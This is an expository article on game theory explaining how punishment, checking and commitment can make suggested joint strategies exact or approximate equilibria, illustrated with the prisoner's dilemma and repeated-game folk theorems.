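# Punishment, checking and approval: making a suggested joint strategy an approximate equilibrium

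## The problem, the terms and one running example

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several players each make a choice and each player's result depends on everyone's choices. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player gains by departing alone. Players can often suggest a combination that would leave all of them better off than the equilibrium does, but some player would then gain by departing from it. Game theorists have responded by adding further rounds, messages, statistical tests, a vote on announced choices, or advance commitments to the game. With the right addition, a player who departs from the suggestion gains little or nothing, so the suggestion becomes an exact or approximate equilibrium of the enlarged game.

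### The running example

The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest game with this difficulty. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell of the table gives Player 1's payoff, then Player 2's.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
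| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose an adviser suggests that both players cooperate. If Player 1 expects Player 2 to comply, cooperating gives Player 1 3 and defecting gives 4. If Player 1 expects Player 2 to defect, cooperating gives 0 and defecting gives 1. Player 1 therefore gets exactly 1 more by defecting, whatever Player 2 does, and the same holds for Player 2. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

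### Equilibrium, exact and approximate

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) defines a finite game as a set of players, a finite set of pure strategies for each player, and a payoff function that assigns each player a number for every combination of pure strategies. In a single play of the prisoner's dilemma, a pure strategy is an action, "cooperate" or "defect". In a game with several rounds, it is a plan that specifies an action for every history the player might see.

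A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each pure strategy, and the player chooses at random according to those probabilities. For example, a player might cooperate with probability 0.9 and defect with probability 0.1. If both players use this strategy, they both cooperate with probability 0.81, exactly one defects with probability 0.18, and both defect with probability 0.01. Each player's expected payoff is then 2.8.

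A joint strategy, or profile, lists one strategy for each player. Write s for a profile, uᵢ(s) for player i's expected payoff, and (s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for the profile in which player i switches to s′ᵢ while the others keep to s. Such a switch by one player alone is a deviation. The profile s is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative s′ᵢ,

uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation gets 0 instead of 1. It is the only equilibrium, since defection does better than cooperation whatever the opponent chooses, and an equilibrium never uses a strategy if another does better against every choice of the opponents. Nash also proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies, a result he had announced in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950). However, the players may well dislike every equilibrium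 of their game.

An ε-equilibrium relaxes the condition by a fixed allowance:

uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − ε.

A strategy profile is an ε-equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. The smallest ε for which this holds is the profile's *incentive gap*. For mutual cooperation the incentive gap is 4 − 3 = 1, because deviating raises a player's payoff from 3 to 4. (Some writers add up the players' gains instead of taking the largest. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of that field, calls this sum NashConv, and for mutual cooperation it is 2.) The size of the gap has to be judged against the scale of the payoffs. Here they run from 0 to 4, so a gap of 1 is a quarter of the range, which is too large for mutual cooperation to count as close to an equilibrium.

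A modest allowance does not by itself make much cooperation possible. Defecting always yields 1 more than cooperating, so a player who cooperates with probability p could gain p in expectation by defecting for certain. A profile is therefore an ε-equilibrium of the single game only if neither player cooperates with probability above ε. If both cooperate with probability p, each expects 1 + 2p. An allowance of 0.1 therefore lets them raise their expected payoffs from 1 to 1.2 each, far below the 3 each would get if both always cooperated.

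### Changing the game

The remaining option is to change the game. The *base game* is the one the players face before anyone adds anything, here the table above. An *extended game* is the base game plus any added rounds, messages, tests, approvals or commitments. The *suggested profile* is the joint strategy that the additions are meant to sustain, here mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3.

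Repetition is the most familiar extension. Suppose the two players meet every day with no known last day, and each stops cooperating for good once either has defected. A player who defects today gains 1 today and loses 2 on every later day. Repetition leaves the single-play incentive gap at 1, but a plan for the repeated game, which includes both the cooperation and the response to a defection, may become an equilibrium.

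The *minmax value* limits how much the players can take away from a deviator. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, define it as the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. If Player 2 cooperates with probability q, Player 1's best response is to defect, which earns 1 + 3q. Player 2 minimizes this by setting q to 0, so the minmax value is 1. In any one round of this base game, punishment can therefore lower a player's payoff from 3 to no less than 1.

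The minmax value also limits which joint strategies are worth suggesting. Suppose the suggestion in a repeated game is that Player 1 cooperates for ever while Player 2 defects for ever. Player 1 would get a payoff of 0 by following it but can get at least 1 in every round by defecting, so no threat will keep Player 1 cooperating. More generally, Flesch and Solan (2022) note in *Repeated Games with Tail-Measurable Payoffs* that every player in an ε-equilibrium receives at least their minmax value minus ε.

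The harshest punishment in the prisoner's dilemma is a single action, but in some other games it is a lottery over actions. *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* (Wärneryd 2014) uses a game in which two players each choose one of two actions. If they choose different actions, one player gets 2 and the other gets 1, depending on who chose which. If they choose the same action, both get nothing. An opponent who sticks to one action can hold a player to 1, but no lower. An opponent who plays one action with probability 1/3 and the other with probability 2/3 can hold the player to 2/3. Randomising therefore makes the punishment more severe, but it also makes it much harder to supervise.

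With three or more players, punishers who secretly coordinate their lotteries can sometimes push a player's payoff lower still. Fudenberg and Maskin rule this out by definition, as does most work on repeated games.

### The incentive gap and the outcome gap

This literature uses "approximation" for two different quantities, the incentive gap and the *outcome gap*. The outcome gap is the distance between the promised payoffs and those the players actually receive. Either gap can be zero while the other is large. Suppose each player is promised 3 and the game is played once. If both cooperate, the outcome gap is 0 and the incentive gap is 1. If both defect, the outcome gap is 2 and the incentive gap is 0.

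A less obvious case comes from repetition. Suppose the players want to split their time evenly between mutual cooperation and rounds in which only Player 1 defects, for average payoffs of 3.5 and 1.5. They alternate, starting with a round in which only Player 1 defects, and any departure leads to mutual defection for ever. Each round counts nine tenths as much as the one before it (this weight is the discount factor, β), and payoffs are expressed as weighted averages per round. Player 2 is most tempted to depart when Player 1 is due to defect. Cooperating in that round is worth about 1.42 and defecting is worth 1, so Player 2 cooperates. Neither player would gain by departing in any other round, so the incentive gap is exactly 0. Yet the players receive about 3.53 and 1.42, because earlier rounds count more and the first one favours Player 1. The outcome gap for Player 2 is about 0.08, and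 it drops below 0.01 with a discount factor of 0.99.

Fudenberg and Maskin make the same point in general terms. When players can only switch between outcomes, discounting and the need to play each outcome a whole number of times limit how closely they can match a target average, so the theorem guarantees payoffs within ε of the target. A public coin toss before each round would remove the discrepancy.

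Papers use ε in two ways. In Flesch and Solan's definition, it measures the gain from deviating. In Fudenberg and Maskin's remark, it measures the distance from the target payoffs, and the equilibrium is exact. Wärneryd's main result is also of the second type. For any two-player finite base game and any achievable target payoffs above both players' minmax values, some extended game has an exact equilibrium with payoffs arbitrarily close to the target.

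Some constructions have both gaps. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies players who agree on mixed strategies, test one another's record of play, and punish forever once a test indicates a deviation. The paper bounds the two gaps separately. Let γ be the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm, meaning a test that indicates a deviation when everyone complied, and let ε be the size of a drift in probabilities that the tests may miss. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and players are patient enough, a player promised v receives between (1 − γ)v and v, and gains at most ε + γ from the deviations that the tests cover.

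Suppose the suggestion is that both players cooperate with probability 0.9, which would give each an expected payoff of 2.8, or 0.7 after dividing by 4 to fit their scale. Take γ = 0.05 and ε = 0.02. In the original units, each player then receives at least 2.66, so the outcome gap is at most 0.14, and the incentive gap may be as large as 0.28.

People sometimes confuse these two distances with a third, how far an approximate equilibrium is from an exact one. This distance can be large even when the incentive gap is small. If the lone defector's payoff drops from 4 to 3.01 and the other payoffs stay the same, mutual cooperation has an incentive gap of only 0.01. But defection still beats cooperation against either choice, so the only exact equilibrium is still mutual defection, where each player gets 1. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) cautions that finding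 an ε-equilibrium need not be a step towards finding an exact one, since there may be no exact one nearby.

### What the players can see

Players can respond to a deviation only if they see some sign of it. Constructions differ mainly in what the players observe.

Players usually observe one another's actions. Flesch and Solan, for instance, let every player see what everyone did at each stage. If the suggestion is to cooperate with certainty, seeing the actions is enough, because a single defection proves a deviation and the others can start punishing in the next round.

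Cheating is harder to detect when the suggestion involves chance. Suppose the suggestion is to cooperate with probability 0.9, and Player 1 secretly uses 0.8, which gains 0.1 per round. A single defection doesn't prove cheating, because a compliant player also defects in about one round out of ten. Over 100 rounds, a compliant player defects about 10 times, give or take 3, and Player 1 about 20 times, so the difference eventually shows. Players who could see the probabilities would catch it at once. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that this could be arranged by letting everybody inspect the outcome of each player's randomising device afterwards, such as a ten-sided die rolled under a cup and then uncovered. Without such inspection, the players need either a statistical test or payoffs that make the randomising player indifferent between the actions.

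At most, a player could see the opponent's whole strategy, including how the opponent would respond to alternatives that never arise. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) illustrates this with a divorcing couple who each hire a lawyer. The lawyers know each other's type. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else, while a tough lawyer is always aggressive. With the payoffs of the running example, each client gets 3 if both lawyers are flexible. A client who switches to a tough lawyer gets only 1, because the other lawyer responds aggressively. Cooperation is therefore an exact equilibrium even though the game is played only once, and there is no outcome gap.

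Wärneryd shows that two players with at least two actions each cannot both see the other's strategy in full and remain free to respond to it in every possible way. Suppose a set contained every possible strategy, where each strategy is a rule that assigns an action to every strategy in the set. We could then define a new rule that responds to any strategy s with an action different from the one s takes against itself. This rule differs from every strategy in the set at least once, so the set was not complete. A workable construction has to restrict either the rules that players may adopt or, as Wärneryd prefers, how finely they can tell the opponent's rules apart.

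Each of these kinds of observation needs its own construction, but the constructions share a few components. A *threat* is a plan by the other players to lower the payoff of anyone who deviates. A *check* determines from the players' observations whether somebody deviated and, if necessary, who. A right to *accept or reject* lets players replace choices already announced with a fixed default outcome. A *commitment* binds a player in advance to a response, so the player need not decide after a deviation whether responding is still worthwhile.

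## Following an agreed course of play and punishing the first to leave it

The simplest construction applies when everyone sees every action and the suggested strategy involves no randomness. The players agree on a *path*, a list of what each of them will do in every round, and keep to it as long as everyone else does. If a player deviates, the others see who it was and hold that player to the minmax value from the next round on. For example, players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can agree to cooperate in every round and to defect forever once anyone defects.

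The agreement also needs a rule for when two players leave in the same round. Flesch and Solan have the others punish whichever of the two comes first in a fixed order, and Fudenberg and Maskin have the players ignore simultaneous departures. Either rule works because, for a Nash equilibrium, the agreement only has to deter a player from leaving alone.

### Where ε and δ enter

Flesch and Solan prove that the construction works, in a lemma they describe as well known. Their games have infinitely many rounds, and changing the actions in any finite number of them does not affect the payoffs. This is true of the long-run average payoff but not of a discounted payoff. In these games, a player's minmax value is the same after every history, because past actions do not affect what the player can still secure.

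Write p\* for the path, fᵢ(p\*) for what it pays player i, and mᵢ for player i's minmax value. The lemma states that if

fᵢ(p\*) > mᵢ − ε

for every player i, then the game has an ε-equilibrium. The path may even pay a player slightly less than the minmax value, as long as the shortfall is below ε.

The proof starts by choosing a positive number δ that is no larger than any player's margin in this inequality:

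δ ≤ fᵢ(p\*) − (mᵢ − ε).

Such a δ exists because there are finitely many players and each margin is positive. It measures how imprecise the punishment may be. In an infinite game the punishers may be able to push a player's payoff as close to mᵢ as they like without ever reaching it, so the proof asks only that they hold the player to mᵢ + δ. The definition of the minmax value guarantees that they have a joint strategy for this after any history. (*Absorbing Blackwell Games* (2022) calls a strategy of this type an ε-punishment strategy.)

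Now let everyone follow p\* and, if player i is the first to leave it, let the others switch to the strategy that holds player i to mᵢ + δ. A player who complies gets fᵢ(p\*). Suppose player i considers some other strategy instead. It may involve chance, so let μ be the probability that player i never actually leaves the path. With probability μ the payoff is fᵢ(p\*), and otherwise the punishment caps it, so the deviation yields at most

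μ fᵢ(p\*) + (1 − μ)(mᵢ + δ).

Subtracting the payoff from compliance leaves a gain of at most

(1 − μ)(mᵢ + δ − fᵢ(p\*)).

The first bracket is at most 1 and, by the choice of δ, the second is at most ε, so no deviation gains more than ε.

If every player gets strictly more than the minmax value on the path, the players can choose δ smaller than the difference. The second bracket is then negative, and the equilibrium is exact. The allowance ε is needed only if some player gets the minmax value or less.

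Suppose, for example, that two players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma care about their long-run averages. The suggested strategy has both defect in 19 of every 20 rounds and only Player 1 defect in the twentieth. Player 1 averages 1.15 and Player 2 averages 0.95. Player 2 could average 1 by always defecting, even under the worst punishment, so the incentive gap is 0.05 and no threat can close it.

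No other construction can weaken the lemma's condition by much, because every ε-equilibrium must give player i a payoff of at least mᵢ − ε. Whatever the others do, player i has a response whose payoff is at least mᵢ or arbitrarily close to it. If the equilibrium gave player i less than mᵢ − ε, switching to such a response would gain more than ε.

The players still need a path that meets the condition. Flesch and Solan show that they can get one from any strategy profile, including a randomized one, that gives each player i at least mᵢ − δ after every history, where mᵢ is the player's minmax value and δ < ε. With probability 1, such a profile generates a sequence of actions that gives every player at least mᵢ − δ, and the players can use one of these sequences as their path. In a two-player game, each player can use a strategy that guarantees almost the minmax value from any point onwards.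 This does not work with three or more players, because the minmax value assumes a best response to the others' strategies, and a player who doesn't know those strategies may be able to guarantee only a lower payoff. Flesch and Solan use other methods to show that a path always exists in that case.

### How patient the players must be

A discounting player cares about the round in which the deviation happens, so a deviator keeps some of the gain. Suppose the suggestion promises a player v in every round, the best payoff the player can get in any round is b, and the punishment pays w in every later round. *Grim trigger* is the strategy of complying until someone deviates and then punishing for ever. Measured as a weighted average per round, complying is worth v and deviating now is worth at most (1 − β)b + βw. Complying is at least as good if

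v ≥ (1 − β)b + βw,

which rearranges to

β ≥ (b − v) / (b − w).

Capitaine and colleagues state this condition for the case where the punishment is to play a Nash equilibrium of the base game forever. When the condition holds for every player, the equilibrium is exact and each player receives exactly v. They define b as the player's highest payoff from any combination of actions. If the player's best deviation from the suggestion yields less than b, the formula requires more patience than necessary.

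In the running example, b = 4, v = 3 and w = 1, so cooperation requires β ≥ 1/3. Counting round by round gives the same answer, because the later losses of 2 per round have a discounted total of 2β/(1 − β), which is at least as large as the immediate gain of 1 when β ≥ 1/3. Sorin (1992) notes in *Repeated Games with Complete Information* that a discounted game can also be read as one that ends at a random time. On that reading, the players can cooperate if each meeting is followed by another with probability at least 1/3.

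*War and Peace*, Aumann's Nobel lecture (2005), gives an example with a much larger temptation. Rowena chooses between a division that gives her and Colin 10 each and one that gives her 100 and him 1. At the same time, Colin decides whether to cancel the division, which leaves both with nothing. He threatens to cancel every later division if Rowena ever chooses the 100. Here b = 100, v = 10 and w = 0, so β must be at least 0.9, which means that a dollar next year must be worth at least 90 cents to Rowena today.

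Grim trigger is still an approximate equilibrium when players are less patient than the threshold. If β is below 1/3 in the running example, the best deviation is to defect at once, which yields 4(1 − β) + β instead of 3, so the incentive gap is 1 − 3β. The gap is 1 when β = 0 (only the current round counts), 0.4 when β = 0.2, and 0.1 when β = 0.3.

Sorin (1986), in *On Repeated Games with Complete Information*, proved that no plan can sustain any cooperation as an exact equilibrium when β is below 1/3. To apply his argument to the running example, consider any equilibrium and any history that can arise in it, and suppose Player 1 is about to cooperate with probability s and Player 2 with probability t. Player 1 expects 1 + 3t − s in this round. By defecting now and for ever, Player 1 would gain s at once and get at least 1 in every later round. Player 1's expected later payoffs in the equilibrium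 must therefore exceed 1 by a discounted total of at least s. By the same reasoning, Player 2's must exceed 1 by a discounted total of at least t.

Call the amount by which the players' combined payoff exceeds 2 the surplus. This round's surplus is 2(s + t), and the discounted total of later surpluses must be at least s + t. The expected surplus in any round is therefore at most twice the discounted total of the later ones. If S is the upper limit of the expected surplus over all rounds, that total is at most Sβ/(1 − β), which gives

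S ≤ 2Sβ/(1 − β).

When β is below 1/3, the factor 2β/(1 − β) is below 1, so S must be 0 and nobody ever cooperates.

Exact equilibria therefore appear abruptly as patience increases. Sorin gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects. Below β = 1/4, the only equilibrium payoffs are 1 each. At exactly 1/4, every combination in which both players get between 1 and 4 becomes an equilibrium payoff. The incentive gap of grim trigger in this game, however, is 1 − 4β, which shrinks steadily to 0 as β rises to 1/4. A player who would not deviate for a gain of 0.01 can therefore cooperate when β is slightly below 1/4.

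### The Nash folk theorem

The same construction can sustain many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. A combination of payoffs is *feasible* if it is a weighted average of the payoff combinations in the base game's table. It is *individually rational* if it gives each player at least their minmax value. The Nash folk theorem states that, when players care about long-run averages, the Nash equilibrium payoffs of the infinitely repeated game are exactly the feasible and individually rational payoffs of the base game.

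In the running example, these payoffs fill a four-sided region with corners (1, 1), (3⅔, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 3⅔). An agreement can therefore give Player 1 at most 3⅔. Player 1 gets this by defecting alone in two thirds of the rounds, while both players cooperate in the rest. Player 2 then averages 1, the same as under punishment, and so has nothing to gain by leaving the agreement.

Sorin proves both directions in a 1992 chapter. Equilibrium payoffs are individually rational because a player can choose the best response in every round to what the others are about to do. Conversely, the players can reach any feasible average payoff, or come as close as they like, by cycling through cells of the table in the right proportions. If that average is also individually rational, punishment deters departures from the cycle. Sorin stresses that the agreement must specify one sequence of actions, not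 a lottery over sequences, because the players might not be able to detect a departure from a lottery.

The theorem holds for bad suggestions as well as good ones. Sorin's example is an agreement to be friendly only on days whose number is prime. In the running example, the players' average payoffs under this agreement would fall towards 1 as primes become rarer, but the threat of punishment would still prevent either player from gaining by deviating.

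Game theorists call the result a folk theorem because they knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. Thomas Schelling stated the idea informally in 1956, observing that many agreements hold only because cheating would deprive the parties of future agreements worth more than the immediate gain (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005, *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory*).

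Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, studied players who discount the future. According to Fudenberg and Maskin, he showed that patient players can sustain any outcome that gives all of them more than some Nash equilibrium of the base game, by threatening to revert to that equilibrium after a deviation. In the prisoner's dilemma, this punishment is as severe as minmax punishment. In Aumann's example, it would not deter Rowena, because the only equilibrium of a single play gives her 100 and reverting to it would reward her greed. Colin needs the harsher threat of cancelling, although carrying it out would also hurt him.

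Fudenberg and Maskin state the version with discounting and minmax punishment. If the suggestion gives every player strictly more than their minmax value, it is a Nash equilibrium for sufficiently patient players. Sorin's chapter describes a counterexample by Forges, Mertens and Neyman to the version without "strictly". In it, Players 1 and 2 each choose heads or tails. Player 1 gets 1 if the choices match, and Player 2 gets 1 if they differ. Player 3 makes no choice and gets 1 if both choose tails.

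Suppose Players 1 and 2 agree to alternate between both choosing tails and choosing differently, which gives all three players a long-run average of 1/2. Players who care only about that average will comply, but players who discount future payoffs will not. The minmax value of Players 1 and 2 is also 1/2, and their payoffs always add up to 1. Neither can therefore be promised more than 1/2 from the next round on, so neither loses anything later by deviating to gain an extra 1 today. For every discount factor below 1, the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability in every round, which gives Player 3 only 1/4.

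The alternation is nevertheless a good approximate equilibrium. With β = 0.99 and random play as the punishment, no player can gain more than about 0.0075 by deviating, and all three receive within 0.003 of the promised 1/2. If an exact equilibrium were required, Player 3 would lose half of the promised payoff.

### When the minmax value changes along the path

In Flesch and Solan's lemma, comparing each player's promised payoff with their minmax value once was enough, because the minmax value never changed. With discounting it does change, since payoffs a player has already collected count towards the total. In the running example with β = 0.2, each player's minmax value before play starts is 1, well below the promised 3. A player who defects in the first round collects 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and punishment cannot push the rest below 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. This raises the player's minmax value to 3.4, which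 is 0.4 more than the promised payoff. The patience condition for grim trigger amounts to making the lemma's comparison just after the deviation.

The same problem arises without discounting whenever play puts someone in a stronger position. Suppose Player 1 can do a job at a cost of 2, and the job is worth 8 to Player 2. The suggested strategy is for Player 2 to pay 5 in advance and Player 1 then to do the job, leaving each 3 better off. At the start, either player can be held to 0, because Player 2 can refuse to pay and Player 1 can refuse to work, so the promised 3 is more than either player's minmax value. But once Player 1 has the money, nobody can take it back, and Player 1's minmax value rises to 5. Player 1 can then leave with 5 instead of doing the job and ending up with 3, so the incentive gap is 2.

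Therefore, at every point where a player could leave the path, that player's payoff from following it must be at least the minmax value that would apply just after leaving, minus ε. Mashiah-Yaakovi and Solan (2009), in *Borel Games with Lower-Semi-Continuous Payoffs*, study games in which players move one at a time. They call a path *viable* if, at every point along it, the path's payoff to the player about to move is at least that player's value at that point. The agreement to pay in advance is not viable, because it fails this comparison after the payment.

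Players can sometimes repair such a path by changing the order of events. Schelling suggested dividing a single bargain into consecutive parts. Suppose Player 2 pays in k equal instalments, Player 1 does a kth of the job after each, and either player can stop for good if the other fails to deliver. After the nth payment, Player 1 can leave with (3n + 2)/k. This exceeds the 3 from completing the bargain only after the last payment, when Player 1 can save 2/k by skipping the last piece of work. Player 2 never gains by stopping. Five instalments reduce the incentive gap from 2 to 0.4, and twenty reduce it to 0.1. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a formal counterpart from 2002, in which Lockwood and Thomas show that two parties can often sustain much larger contributions to a shared project by taking turns than by contributing once.

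### Mertens and Neyman's existence result

Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman used the same idea to prove that every game of *perfect information* has an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0, even if the game never ends, provided that payoffs are bounded and meet a technical condition called measurability. In a game of perfect information, players move one at a time and see every earlier move, as in chess. Mertens published the result in a 1987 article.

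In the construction that Mashiah-Yaakovi and Solan describe, each player i has an imaginary contest in which they try to maximise their own payoff and all the others try to minimise it. An earlier theorem by Donald Martin guarantees that each such contest has a definite value. In the real game, each player starts with a strategy that is optimal to within ε/2 in their own contest. Together these strategies produce a path. If player i leaves it, the others switch to strategies that are optimal to within ε/2 against player i.

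The strategies must be almost optimal from every point the path reaches, not only from the start. Suppose player i is about to move and the value of player i's contest at that point is x. Staying on the path yields at least x − ε/2. No move can raise the value above x, because x already assumes that player i moves as well as possible, so leaving yields at most x + ε/2. Player i can therefore gain at most ε by leaving. The minmax value may change any number of times, because each player's strategy adjusts to it.

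The path constructed in the theorem may be far worse than the one an adviser would suggest. In the job example, Player 1's best strategy in the imaginary contest is to keep the money, and Player 2's is not to pay, so the construction leads to no deal and each player gets 0. The theorem shows that some approximate equilibrium exists, but an adviser wants to know whether a particular suggestion is one. Punishing may also lower the punishers' own payoffs, so they may be reluctant to do it.

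Nobody has extended the result to all *stochastic games*, in which players move simultaneously and their actions, together with chance, determine which of several base games, or states, they face next. Flesch and Solan (2022), in *Stochastic Games with General Payoff Functions*, prove that such a game always has a profile that gives every player a payoff of at least their minmax value minus ε after every history. This profile may not be an equilibrium, because it may require players to randomise, and a player can then shift the probabilities without visibly leaving the path. They prove only that an ε-equilibrium exists from some history onwards, and the players may never reach that history.

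Under a stricter standard, a profile must remain an ε-equilibrium in every sufficiently long version of the game. Nicolas Vieille proved in 2000 that such profiles exist when there are two players and finitely many states and actions. For three or more players the question is still open, according to *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026). The paper also credits Solan and Vieille with showing that such profiles exist for any number of players if a mediator can send the players private signals during play.

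## Making the punishers willing to punish

In a Nash equilibrium nobody deviates, so nobody ever has to carry out the punishment. A threat that would hurt the punishers therefore costs them nothing to make. Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in *A Course in Game Theory*, illustrate the problem with this base game:

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 2, 3 | 1, 5 |
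| **Player 1 plays D** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Suppose the suggestion is that both play A in every round. Player 2 can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by switching to D. Player 1 can then hold Player 2's payoff to 1 by playing D, and the threat to do so for ever makes the suggestion a Nash equilibrium when β is at least 1/2. But D always gives Player 1 a payoff of 0, while A gives at least 1, so once Player 2 has deviated, Player 1 would do better to play A than to carry out the threat.

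A profile is *subgame perfect* if, after every possible history, including those that would never occur if everyone complied, no player can gain by changing strategy for the rest of the game. With discounting, we don't need to check every alternative strategy. Osborne and Rubinstein state that a profile is subgame perfect if and only if it passes the *one-deviation test*, which requires that, after any history, no player can gain by departing from the profile in a single round and then returning to it.

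In the example, the players must be more patient for the threat to be credible. Player 1 can always get 1 per round by playing A, so every subgame-perfect continuation must give Player 1 at least 1 on average. It must also give Player 2 at least 2, because Player 2 gets at least 1 more than Player 1 in every cell of the table. Player 2 therefore gets at least 5(1 − β) + 2β by deviating, which exceeds the promised 3 when β is below 2/3. When β is between 1/2 and 2/3, the suggestion is an exact Nash equilibrium, but no credible threat supports it.

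### Returning to a one-shot equilibrium

Friedman's punishment, a permanent return to a Nash equilibrium of the base game, is credible on its own. Each player's action is a best response in the current round and has no effect on later rounds, so nobody gains by refusing to punish. Fudenberg and Maskin note that Friedman was explicitly concerned only with Nash equilibria, although his strategies are also subgame perfect. Grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma is one example, so players there need no more patience to sustain cooperation under subgame perfection than under Nash equilibrium.

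But as with Rowena in Aumann's example, reversion can reward the deviator. In the only one-shot equilibrium of the table above, Player 1 plays A and Player 2 plays D, which gives Player 2 a payoff of 5.

### Punishing for a limited time, and punishing those who don't punish

The punishers can also stop once the deviator has lost more than they gained by deviating. In the example, Player 2 gains 2 by deviating and loses 2 in each round of punishment, so two rounds are enough. Both players then return to A. If they care only about long-run averages, Player 1 loses nothing by punishing, because two bad rounds do not change the average of an infinite sequence.

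With discounting, the two rounds do affect Player 1's payoff. Player 1 could play A in both and get 1 each time instead of 0. If nobody responds to this failure to punish, Player 1's discounted average payoff per round from that point on rises by 1 − β², which is 0.19 when β = 0.9 and about 0.02 when β = 0.99. Limited punishment is therefore approximately subgame perfect for patient players, and the incentive gap shrinks to 0 as β approaches 1.

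To close the gap entirely, the players can threaten to punish anyone who fails to punish, anyone who fails to carry out that second punishment, and so on. Aumann and Shapley, and separately Rubinstein, used this approach for players who don't discount. Fudenberg and Maskin use an example to show how it can fail when players do discount. Two players each choose C or D. They get 1 each if both choose C and −1 each if both choose D. If they choose differently, the one who chose C gets 0 and the other gets −2. The minmax value is 0, and a player who holds the other to it gets −2 per round.

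Suppose a public random draw tells both players to choose C with probability 3/4 and D otherwise, for an average of 1/2 each. A player told to choose D gains 1 by choosing C. Without discounting, the deviator must then spend at least 2 rounds at the minmax value to cancel this gain. The punisher gets −2 in each of these rounds, and will accept this only if threatened with at least 11 rounds at the minmax value. Enforcing those 11 rounds requires a threat of 56, and enforcing the 56 requires a threat of 281. Players who don't discount can continue this sequence for ever. With β = 0.99, the required lengths are 3, 18 and 187 rounds. The sequence ends there because a player would not spend 187 rounds at −2 even if threatened with the minmax value for ever.

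For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin solve this by punishing both at once. After any deviation, each player minmaxes the other for a fixed number of rounds, then both return to the suggestion. If either deviates during the punishment, it starts again. In the C and D game, one round in which both choose D is enough when β is at least 2/3. A player who chooses C in that round gains 1, but then gets −1 in another punishment round instead of an average of 1/2, which is a loss of 1.5β.

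The punishment must be long enough to cancel the gain from deviating, but short enough that players prefer enduring it and returning to the suggestion over getting their minmax values for ever. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that such a length always exists for patient players if the suggestion gives both of them strictly more than their minmax values. In the game in the table, two rounds work when β is at least about 0.71. Player 1 then prefers getting 0 for two rounds and 2 for ever after to refusing and getting 1 for ever.

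### Rewarding the punishers

With three or more players, there may be no combination of actions that minmaxes everyone at once. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which no other punishment scheme works either. Three players each choose heads or tails, and all three get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, so a suggestion that gives everyone an average of 0.1 is a Nash equilibrium for patient players, but it is not subgame perfect however patient they are.

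This is because, in any round, at least two of the three players each choose the same side, heads or tails, with probability at least 1/2. If the third player chooses that side too, all three match with probability at least 1/4. So in every round some player can secure at least 1/4. Let w be the lowest payoff in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. The player who can secure 1/4 now also gets at least w afterwards, and everyone's payoffs are the same, so w ≥ (1 − β)/4 + βw, which simplifies to w ≥ 1/4.

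Fudenberg and Maskin's general scheme pays the punishers once they have finished:

1. Everyone follows the suggestion until one player, say Player 1, deviates.
2. The others hold Player 1 to the minmax value for L rounds, enough to cancel any gain from deviating.
3. Everyone then moves permanently to a new path, which gives Player 1 less than the original suggestion did. Each punisher gets slightly more on this path than on the path that would have followed their own punishment.
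4. If anyone deviates during steps 2 or 3, step 2 starts again with that player as the target.

A punisher weighs a temporary cost against a permanent reward. Suppose refusing to punish would improve a punisher's payoff by at most c per round for L rounds, and the reward is worth r per round for ever afterwards. Punishing is worthwhile if

c(1 − βᴸ) < rβᴸ.

With c = 2, L = 5 and r = 0.1, this requires β to be above about 0.990. The reward can be arbitrarily small, but a smaller one requires more patience.

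The scheme needs payoffs that can vary player by player, because a path that rewards Player 2 for punishing Player 1 must not reward Player 1 just as much. Payoffs in the matching game cannot vary this way. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore assume *full dimensionality*, which means that any player's payoff can feasibly be raised or lowered while the others' stay fixed.

*The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games* (Abreu, Dutta and Smith, 1994) shows that a weaker condition is enough. It requires that no player's payoffs always equal a constant plus a positive multiple of another player's. If this holds and each player cares at least somewhat about the outcome, the players can find one path for each of them such that everyone does worse on their own path than on anybody else's. These paths provide the necessary rewards. Directly opposed interests cause no difficulty, since whatever hurts one player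 helps the other. The paper also corrects a small error in Fudenberg and Maskin's construction, which did not cover targets on the lower boundary of the feasible payoffs.

### Penal codes

Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, proved that players can produce any pure-strategy subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome with only n + 1 paths, where n is the number of players. One is the path they intend to follow, and each of the others is a punishment for one player. If a player deviates from any path, including that player's own punishment, everyone moves to the start of that player's punishment path, so the players don't need a different response to every deviation after every history. Abreu calls this a *simple* strategy profile, and the collection of punishments a *penal code*.

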